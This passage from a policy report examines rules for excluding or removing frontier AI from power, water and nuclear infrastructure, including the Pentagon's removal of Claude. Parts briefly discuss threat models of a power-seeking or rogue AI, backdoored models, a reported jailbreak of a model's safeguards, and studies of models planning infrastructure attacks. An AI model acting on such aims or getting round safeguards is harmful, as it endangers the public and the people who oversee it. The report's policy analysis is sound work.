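None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure. For AI inside certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The European Union blames the delay on late technical standards and on national authorities that were not ready. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

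Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being finished. Companies should therefore plan for December 2027, although legislators have already moved the date once and could move it again.

The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a supplier that sells one copy of an alarm-ranking system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

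Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and warned that it rewards companies for releasing their riskiest systems early, since those systems would otherwise be subject to the most requirements (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

The exemption arguably makes sense for a narrow model that has forecast pump failures for ten years, because making its owner document it from scratch would be wasteful. Frontier models are different, because suppliers replace them every few months. If replacing the model counts as a significant change of design, most products that use them will soon lose the exemption. If it doesn't, a supplier could put a much more capable model into an exempt product without taking on any of the new duties. Regulators will have to settle this before anyone can judge the exemption properly.

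### American rules for the grid and nuclear plants

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but some of its older rules restrict AI without mentioning it. The strongest are NERC's reliability standards for the electricity grid. They are mandatory once federal regulators approve them, and the maximum penalty is more than $1 million per violation per day.

The security standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect the main grid within 15 minutes. For its more important systems, a utility must keep a record of the software, including any language models, and authorise and document changes to it. At the most important control centres, it must also test changes before making them.

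This works well for a program that changes four times a year, but much less well for AI. A model that a supplier hosts elsewhere can start behaving differently without any change to the programs on the utility's own computers. Even if the utility runs the model itself, the required tests check whether a change has weakened security controls, not whether the new version gives worse advice about switching a line. Software that forecasts tomorrow's demand may be outside the standards altogether, because its errors take hours to affect the grid.

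Another standard requires certified human operators in the control rooms that run the main grid. This is valuable, but it doesn't limit how much of the operators' thinking an AI does. Most local distribution networks fall outside NERC's standards, so state regulators are responsible for them. New York's regulator began collecting lists of AI uses only this autumn.

Nuclear plants have the tightest rules. Under long-standing federal regulations, only licensed operators may work a reactor's controls, and an AI cannot hold a licence. The rules do allow some automation, and reactors have always had some automatic controls. But the owner must get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before making a change that would raise the risk of an accident more than minimally or create a new kind of malfunction. It would be very hard to show that adding a frontier model would do neither, because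 nobody can list the model's possible outputs.

The owner has to make the safety case for such a model, and without one the model stays out, so the commission doesn't need to decide whether it is dangerous. For anyone who worries about unknown dangers, this is much better than requiring the regulator to prove harm first. The arrangement may change, though, because an executive order of May 2025 required the commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months and to license reactors faster.

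Federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and plan for emergencies, including cyberattacks, but it has no rules about AI. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to the states' routine inspections of water systems. Several states and the water industry sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement within months. A rule about AI would probably meet at least as much resistance.

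### Montana's missing off switch

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) directly addresses AI that controls critical infrastructure. When a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls a facility wholly or partly, the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework.

The original bill also required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, but legislators removed this requirement. Operators now only have to write a policy, and only after deploying the system, when it is too late for the policy to influence the decision to deploy.

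The definitions weaken the law further. A system is "critical" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. The Act also exempts technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language if its terms of use forbid unlawful content, as those of most commercial chatbots do. An AI adviser in a control room could therefore fall outside the law because its terms of use forbid such content, whether or not its advice is safe.

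The Act contains no penalty or provision for inspection. The codified version, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), refers operators to "ISO/IEC 4200", but the international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001. The error is a small sign that the text received little technical checking.

Most of the Act protects people's right to use computers. Any state or local restriction on lawful private computing that infringes property or free-expression rights must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Act lists risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure as such an interest, so the existing duty to have such policies is safe. But the Act, the state's only AI law for infrastructure, could make it harder to keep AI out, because a Montana town that wanted to ban frontier models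 from private control rooms would have to show that no milder restriction would work.

### Rules based on capability

A government can also regulate the model before it reaches any utility. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models, and presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, as Legal 500 notes. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

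California passed a law in September 2025 with a threshold ten times higher. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not control who may install the models.

The main advantage of capability rules is that they can protect every operator at once, including small waterworks with nobody to evaluate a model. But they miss models with low capability and high authority, such as a small one that sets a town's chlorine dose. The number of calculations used in training is also a crude measure of capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training. And once a regulator has allowed a model, these rules do little to control whether a utility gives it the password to a controller.

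*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article on the news site Transformer, compares the three proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a utility could not assume that an available model had met one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which would do much more to keep dangerous models from reaching utilities. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

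The liability provision could matter most for infrastructure. An electricity company that deploys a risky AI bears only part of the cost of a blackout, and the provision would shift some of the rest to the developer. The developer might then forbid the use of its model in control rooms, or charge so much for it that utilities preferred a conventional controller. The provision would help less if a person misused the model or an operator followed its bad advice, since a court might not see either as an unintended action by the model.

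None of the three was law in early December. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to begin again.

### Rules based on supplier or country

Governments have been much more willing to exclude named suppliers. In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical information infrastructure from buying products from the American chipmaker Micron, on security grounds. Since 2021 Texas has prohibited contracts that would give companies owned or controlled from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia access to critical infrastructure, including the power grid and water treatment. Governments have also acted against domestic suppliers, as the Pentagon did with its order against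 Anthropic.

Such rules are fairly easy to apply, because an inspector can read the name on an invoice without understanding how the product works, and a purchasing department can comply without hiring an AI specialist. They are also a reasonable response to the fear that a hostile government could order a supplier to sabotage its customers.

Rules based on origin are a poor response to the danger that a model has aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model from California is as dangerous to a Texas power station as one from Beijing, and the Texas law would allow it. A model's origin is also harder to establish than an electrical transformer's. Several of the best models with freely downloadable weights are Chinese. If an American company downloads one, adapts it and sells it inside a maintenance product, the utility has a contract only with the American company, so the law would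 probably not apply, even though any backdoor from the original training might still be there.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest example of governments agreeing to keep AI out of something concerns a single decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over that decision. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment two years earlier.

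None of these commitments is a treaty. In December 2024, the US Congress added to its annual defence law a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The statement gives the commitment some legal standing but sets no penalty. A stronger 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have denied federal money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

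Agreement was possible partly because it required little of either country. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither country had to give up a system it was known to be using. The agreement also doesn't reduce any company's sales or raise any customer's bill. Decisions to use nuclear weapons are rare and easy to identify, and only nine countries have such weapons. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

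Pump scheduling is very different from the nuclear example because waterworks adjust their pumps many times a day, save money by doing it well, and number in the tens of thousands. The nuclear example is therefore only modest evidence that governments could exclude AI from whole sectors. It is much better evidence that they could agree to exclude it from a short list of specific functions, such as disabling a reactor's safety system, where frontier AI has little benefit and a mistake could be disastrous.

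Verification would be very difficult. The satellites that count missile silos can't show what software runs in a command bunker. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret computers in the world, and the host could change the software the day after the visit. The Lima statement provides for no inspections, so for now the commitment depends on each government wanting to keep it. The two sides could still describe their launch procedures to each other, hold joint exercises, or agree on what "human control" means. These steps would make misunderstandings less likely but wouldn't prove compliance.

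The two countries' promise to keep the decision human also doesn't cover advice from AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. A future officer might receive the same false alarm with a fluent AI assessment explaining why it is probably real. Both countries would still be keeping their promise, because a human would make the decision. This is a serious gap, since people in experiments often accept wrong advice from an automated aid.

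### Governments that want more AI

Some officials write restrictions on AI, while others set targets for adopting it. China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, aims for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A plan for the energy sector followed within weeks. It calls for at least five specialised large models to be in deep use by 2027 across industries such as power grids, electricity generation, coal, and oil and gas.

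Specialised models for the grid might be much safer than a general-purpose agent, depending on what they are connected to. But a target of this kind rewards officials for the number of deployments. A grid company that tested AI carefully and decided to keep it out of its control room would appear to be falling behind.

The American Genesis Mission has less to do with operating infrastructure. President Donald Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research by using AI with the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. It does not require utilities to install anything, but it gives the Department of Energy, which leads federal work on the energy sector's security, a strong interest in AI's success. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directly encourages owners of critical infrastructure to use AI tools for cyberdefence.

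That advice may well be right, because attackers already have AI and a small utility can't employ enough people to watch its network all night. But a defensive tool needs wide access to work, so a blanket rule against AI would conflict with a policy meant to protect the same equipment. The European draft avoids this conflict by leaving purely defensive tools out of the high-risk category, so the safeguards for that category don't apply to them.

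### Whether anyone would catch a violation

Even a well-written rule needs enforcement, and nuclear plants are in the best position because resident federal inspectors work at each one. NERC's regional bodies audit the operators of major control centres about every three years. A supplier could replace a frontier model several times between audits, so the auditors would have to rely on logs, which the utility might not have.

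Europe will depend heavily on providers assessing themselves. A provider decides what its system is for, judges whether it is high-risk and, if so, checks that it complies. National authorities can ask for the documents and investigate, but only for systems they know about. The list of designated critical operators may also be confidential. Operators can demand compliant products without revealing their status, as the European Commission argues, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a particular waterworks is following the rules or is exempt.

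The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Suppose a utility with a turnover of €2 billion gains €5 million a year from an AI system that breaks the rules. Its maximum fine is €60 million. If the company cares only about money, even that fine deters it only if the chance of being caught in a given year is above 8.3%, or about one in 12. If it were inspected only once in 20 years, it would expect to profit from breaking the rules. Each country also decides how far to fine public bodies, which supply the water in much of Europe.

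Expertise may be the hardest thing to provide. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and it will also be the only supervisor of many products that developers build on their own models. Infrastructure is an exception and stays with national authorities. This makes sense because a national energy regulator understands substations and the AI Office does not. But the regulator would then have to judge whether an agent's behaviour in a test helps predict its behaviour in a heatwave, which METR and Anthropic's own researchers have struggled to judge with confidence. It would be much easier to check that a control room has no connection to a general-purpose model.

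## Taking out AI that is already in use

The claim that powerful AI can be kept out of critical infrastructure depends on being able to remove it, because some operators will adopt AI before any rule forbids it, and a model may prove dangerous only after long use. An inspector can easily check that a control room has no connection to a general-purpose model if it never had one, but if operators have worked with a model there for two years, someone must first remove it while keeping the service running.

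### What removal involves

Replacing the model itself is usually quick. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that it takes minutes, and quotes a source close to Palantir, the data company that hosted Anthropic's Claude on secret American military networks, who called it simple. Most of the work is changing everything people have built around the model.

The owner has to find every use of the model to be sure of removing it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises American defence contractors, who had to stop using Claude in military work this year, to look for indirect uses as well as direct ones. A second article on the site, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, gives examples such as an accounting system that runs on Claude or another supplier's tool that contains it. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's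 products entirely because it is unclear which uses the ban covers. A utility would have the same trouble finding every use, and poor records and staff using AI without approval would make it worse.

Staff also adjust prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to do a job, and the workflows that link several automated steps. They do this until both work well with one model, and both may work badly with its replacement. Removing a model also leaves behind the software it has already written. Pentagon staff, for example, used Claude Code widely for programming, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. The remaining code doesn't matter if the owner only wants to drop a supplier. But if the owner fears that the model planted flaws on purpose, engineers have to review or rewrite the code as well, which could take far longer than replacing the model.

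The owner then has to test the substitute and get it approved. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Staff need retraining too, because each model makes different mistakes. People who have used one for months know which answers to double-check. Kahn worries that automation bias may be slightly worse just after a switch, when people are still looking for Claude's mistakes and the new model is making different ones. This would be a good reason for a control room to switch in a mild season, with extra staff on shift.

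If there is no substitute for the AI, the owner has to go back to the earlier way of doing the work. At the Pentagon, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. They could do this because they still had the software and remembered how to use it.

### Whether people can still do the work by hand

The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment got slightly worse at manual control after two hours with the most automated aid. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at work in four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help them spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

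The doctors were experienced, and each period lasted only three months. Because the study compared one period with another, other changes, such as in the doctors' workload, may have contributed to the drop. The study also can't show whether the skill would return with practice. Even so, a drop of that size within months is worrying for a plant that expects its operators to take over from AI after five years.

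Some skills last much better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as tracking their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

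For infrastructure, this suggests that an operator will probably remember how to open a valve but may struggle to decide which valve to open. General-purpose AI mostly gives advice, so it takes over these decisions, and the skill of making them seems to fade faster. To test its fallback, a utility would need to give operators confusing readings and see whether they can work out what is wrong without the AI, because checking that the hand controls turn would not reveal the problem.

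A working fallback is valuable. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, although their control systems took much longer to repair. They could do this because the breakers had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them.

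Regular practice at working without AI need not take much time. Suppose a waterworks with two 12-hour shifts a day runs one shift a month without its AI. That is 12 of 730 shifts a year, or 1.6%. With five crews, however, each crew would practice only every five months, which may be too seldom for the harder decisions. Practice also has greater drawbacks where the AI does more, because the plant gives up the AI's benefits during the exercise and accepts some risk of human error.

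### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The best-documented removal of a frontier model from an essential service was in American defence this year. The military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and it was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

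In mid-February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that an official had conceded it would be hard for the Pentagon to replace Claude quickly, because other companies were behind in specialised government uses.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months. About 90 minutes later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. Anthropic had already offered to help with a smooth move to another provider. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who said American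 forces used Claude in that attack and were still using it afterwards.

Sources date the formal designation to 3, 4 or 5 March, probably because they describe different steps. Hegseth made the determination on 3 March, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon notified the company on 4 March. The Pentagon announced on 5 March that it had done so, Fortune (2026) reported.

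The Pentagon issued instructions for carrying out the decision in a memo dated 6 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including key systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyberwarfare. Contractors had the same time to stop using them in work for the Pentagon. Only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Anyone requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

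Many users didn't want to comply. Reuters reported in March that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. Developers were frustrated at losing agents they had built to search huge amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Other officials and contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

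The Pentagon's use of Claude in the war made it harder to start replacing the model. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Hegseth's six-month period ended on 27 August, and the memo's 180-day period ended on 2 September. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete and would finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes this as a migration of classified systems to other companies' frontier models. Michael did not make clear whether the 90% referred to systems, users or amounts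 of work, and the remaining 10% could easily have been the hardest to move.

On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The statement came 220 days after Trump's order and about a month after the memo's deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes the same statement.

Michael later made a narrower claim. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when he was asked on television on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", for supply-chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. He may have been speaking loosely, or some other use may have continued. The claim that use has ended relies on the Pentagon's own statements.

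### The disagreement about Maven

Accounts differ most about Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Palantir operates the system, and analysts use it to find satellite images and drone footage. They have also used Claude and other models with it for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Some of Maven's prompts and workflows came from Claude Code, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model.

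On 10 September, Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC, in a report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, that the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before the October statement, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Several also said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that staff had used it there. One said that employees had kept using Anthropic's tools, including the powerful Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

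The two accounts may be partly compatible. The BBC's sources said Claude was in use somewhere in the Pentagon at the end of September, but they were less exact about when people last used it through Maven. Palantir could have moved the main system off Claude in early summer while some older workflows kept using it. Some users could also have had exemptions or reached Claude by another route. Michael may also have overstated the progress because he was defending the policy, or some of the sources may have had outdated information.

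Whichever of these readings is right, well-placed people disagreed about whether a famous model was still running in one of the Pentagon's most important systems seven months after the order to remove it. A regulator trying to remove a less famous model from several hundred utilities would probably find it even harder to learn which of them were still using it.

### What a seven-month removal can prove

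The Pentagon case is good evidence that a determined owner can remove one supplier's model from work in which it is deeply embedded. The Pentagon did this during a war, against many users' wishes, and in less time than Saunders estimates it takes to certify a new system. It may have hurried the approvals, or changing the model inside an approved system may have taken less work than approving a new one.

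But the Pentagon replaced Claude with other frontier models, including ones from OpenAI and xAI. An analyst who used to summarise reports with Claude could summarise them with ChatGPT instead. Vincent quotes Michael's claim that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better and found Grok much faster. Whether or not that is right, the switch did not show how well Pentagon staff could work without any frontier model, so the case does not test the stronger version of the exclusion claim.

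Claude's role also made it easier to remove. Kahn described it in March as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and it had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. Equipment keeps running when an AI that only gives advice is removed. An AI that sent commands to a grid's circuit breakers would be harder to replace, because the owner would have to keep the grid stable during the change.

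The Pentagon objected to Claude because Anthropic's restrictions kept the model from doing things the military wanted done, not because it regarded Claude as dangerous in the sense that worries Carlsmith. It could therefore go on using Claude for months while it looked for a replacement. If it had believed that Claude might deliberately give bad advice about targets, a six-month phase-out would have been reckless, and it would have had to choose between trusting the model and going back to manual work in the first days of a war.

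A total ban does more damage to useful work than a partial one, but it spares officials hundreds of arguments about which uses are safe. In the legal fight over the Pentagon's ban, Anthropic argued that the department could have used less drastic measures. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the ban by two votes to one, and accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of each system. Governments that want to exclude AI from only a few functions would have to decide in advance which uses are safe.

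The same ruling gives the American government broad power over suppliers. The court held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive, because the law concerns what a supplier does to its product. National Law Review warns that this could cover any developer that can push out updates. The government could presumably use the power against a model it thought unsafe, but the power applies to federal purchasing, so it would not cover most private power stations and town waterworks. In August a judge in California had set aside a separate designation under a narrower law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

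### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A much faster withdrawal took place while the Pentagon's slow one was still under way. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

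The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to look for software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. It then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day.

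There is little public evidence about what users did during those 19 days. They could easily switch to other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and those of rival companies. Fable 5 had been public for less than two weeks, so few organisations could have built much around it or forgotten how they worked before it. This made it an easy case of removal, and a similar order two years after a model's release might be much more disruptive.

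It does show that a developer can cut off a model it hosts almost immediately, however many organisations use it. This is a safety advantage over older technology. The developer cannot do the same to a copy that a utility has downloaded and runs on its own computers. Running a model locally protects a utility from losing it without warning, but it also means somebody has to contact every such utility to get a dangerous model switched off.

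### Huawei equipment in American networks

An older removal programme for small companies ran short of money. In 2020 the United States began to require many of its smaller telephone and internet companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, because officials feared that China could use it to spy on or disrupt networks. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse them.

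That was far too little. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, approved 126 applications with costs totaling about $4.98 billion and averaging roughly $40 million each. It could pay only 39.5% of those costs. Each company was supposed to finish within a year of its first payment, but the commission had to grant many extensions. In May 2024 it told Congress that nearly 40% of the companies could not finish without more money. Congress allowed it to borrow the missing $3.08 billion that December, almost five years after the original law.

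Telephone equipment is physically harder to replace than an AI model. Crews have to climb towers, often in remote places where snow stops work for months. But the equipment is easier to find, because an inspector can read the maker's name on the box. The companies could also buy very similar equipment from Ericsson or Nokia. Like the Pentagon, they changed suppliers but kept using the technology.

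A law that required thousands of small waterworks to remove AI without funding the work would probably stall in the same way, because the owners could not afford to comply and could not stop supplying water. It would be cheaper to pay for the fallback before they install the AI, while the old equipment and the people who understand it are still there.

### The argument that AI will become too embedded to switch off

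People who expect AI to become impossible to remove usually accept that someone could cut the power to a data centre, but they argue that doing so will become so damaging that nobody responsible will choose it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces the human work those systems depend on, without any AI suddenly seizing power. In infrastructure, this could happen as old controls wear out, the people who understood them retire, and planners start to build systems that only an AI can run.

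Suppose an electricity company receives a warning that its AI may be dangerous, and needs a week to investigate. Leaving the AI on during that week might cause a disaster costing $20 billion. A regulator who counts everybody's losses should switch it off if the expected loss from leaving it on is greater than the cost of a week without it. The table uses invented costs for three situations.

| Situation | Cost of a week without the AI | Chance of disaster that justifies switching off |
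|---|---|---|
| The AI is new and staff still use the old methods | $1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| The AI is embedded, but staff rehearse the fallback | $50 million | 1 in 400 |
| The AI is embedded and the fallback no longer works | $2 billion | 1 in 10 |

If the evidence suggests a 1% chance of disaster, the regulator should switch the AI off in the first two situations and leave it on when the fallback no longer works. Leaving it on would be the right decision at the time, even though it would mean accepting a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster in a single week. The company would have made the mistake years earlier, by letting its fallback decay to save a little money.

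Politics would probably also make removal harder. Pentagon staff delayed giving up Claude even though they had direct orders and could expect another frontier model as a replacement. People who stood to lose frontier AI altogether would have much stronger reasons to resist. Some of the losses they warned about would be real, and those would be easier to demonstrate than a disaster that hasn't happened.

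A country can sometimes switch off a technology it relies on heavily. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, nuclear reactors produced nearly a third of Japan's electricity. By May 2012 all of them were offline, and from September 2013 none ran for almost two years. Japan spent more than ¥3 trillion a year (about $30 billion) on extra fuel and asked people to save power. It had enough electricity because it still had gas, oil and coal plants and the staff to run them. A country that had scrapped those plants would have had to keep its reactors running, even if its people were afraid of them.

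Using several suppliers is the cheaper way to keep the option of removing a model. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic. A utility that already sends a tenth of its work to a second model can move the rest fairly quickly if the first one fails or its developer withdraws it. But if Christiano is right that the trouble comes from how developers now train their models, the second model may have the same fault as the first. Easy switching could also leave a utility less able to work without AI, because managers who can move to another model have less reason to pay for practice without any.

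Practicing running the plant without the AI deals with that case, and it matters more than having a switch to turn the AI off. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI told California's governor in October that it backed a requirement for "effective shutdown controls". Two weeks later, a paper by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant. The June withdrawal supports her view for models hosted by their developer, since Anthropic could already turn its model off. A switch would be more useful for an agent running on a utility's own computers, but operators would still hesitate to use it if they had never run the plant without the agent. The simplest way to find out whether they can is to turn the agent off on an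 ordinary weekday, with a full crew on shift and the agent ready to be restarted if something goes wrong.

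## How much exclusion would reduce catastrophic risk

Even if every power station, waterworks and telephone company removed general-purpose AI from its operational technology and kept it out, some danger would remain. A ban controls only where operators install AI, and several kinds of disaster don't depend on that.

### Which dangers need AI on the inside

Of the catastrophic risks, accidents depend most on AI being installed. A model outside the control room cannot rank a cooling failure 150th, and 20 utilities can't all follow the same bad advice from a model if none of them consults it. Exclusion would therefore prevent nearly all accidents caused by AI. The rest would come from AI-assisted designs, forecasts and purchased software, where engineers usually have time to find mistakes. But tired operators also cause accidents, and an AI would prevent some of those. If an AI adviser prevented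 two accidents for each one it caused, banning it would make accidents more common, though perhaps less likely to happen everywhere at once.

Excluding AI from a utility stops attackers from hijacking its AI assistant, but not from using their own AI to break in from outside. Attackers can switch from the first method to the second, so exclusion prevents fewer attacks than the number of hijackings it rules out.

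Exclusion would slow an AI that sought power for itself. An AI not installed in a utility would have to break in or persuade somebody to help. But it might instead start with its developer's own computers, where a ban on AI in control rooms would not apply.

Keeping AI out could also make an emergency response less harmful. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND researcher Vermeer considers what governments could do about a hostile AI that had spread around the world. One option, shutting down the internet, would severely disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't fully work, because the network has many alternative routes. Attempting it would do much less harm to a country whose power and water ran without AI or the internet.

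The table uses invented figures to show how these effects might add up over ten years. The third column allows for attackers switching methods.

| Danger | Chance of catastrophe without exclusion | Share that exclusion prevents | Chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental failure | 2% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Attack by people | 3% | 20% | 2.4% |
| An AI seeking power | 1% | 30% | 0.7% |
| Total (approximate) | 6% | 47% | 3.2% |

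With these figures, perfect exclusion would prevent just under half of the danger, and attacks by people would make up three quarters of what remained. If better AI doubled the chance of such attacks to 6%, exclusion would lower the total from 9% to 5.6%, a reduction of only 38%. The value of exclusion therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps attackers outside the plant.

### Attacks from outside

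AI models have become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated multi-step cyberattacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems.

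Industrial equipment used to be harder to hack because it is so specialised. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes how the cybersecurity company Frenos tested whether AI could supply the knowledge that hackers lacked. Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, succeeded in 36%.

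Planning an attack is much easier than carrying one out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* notes that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Frenos also said its tests did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The open-weight result is still worrying, because a developer can't withdraw a model that attackers have already downloaded.

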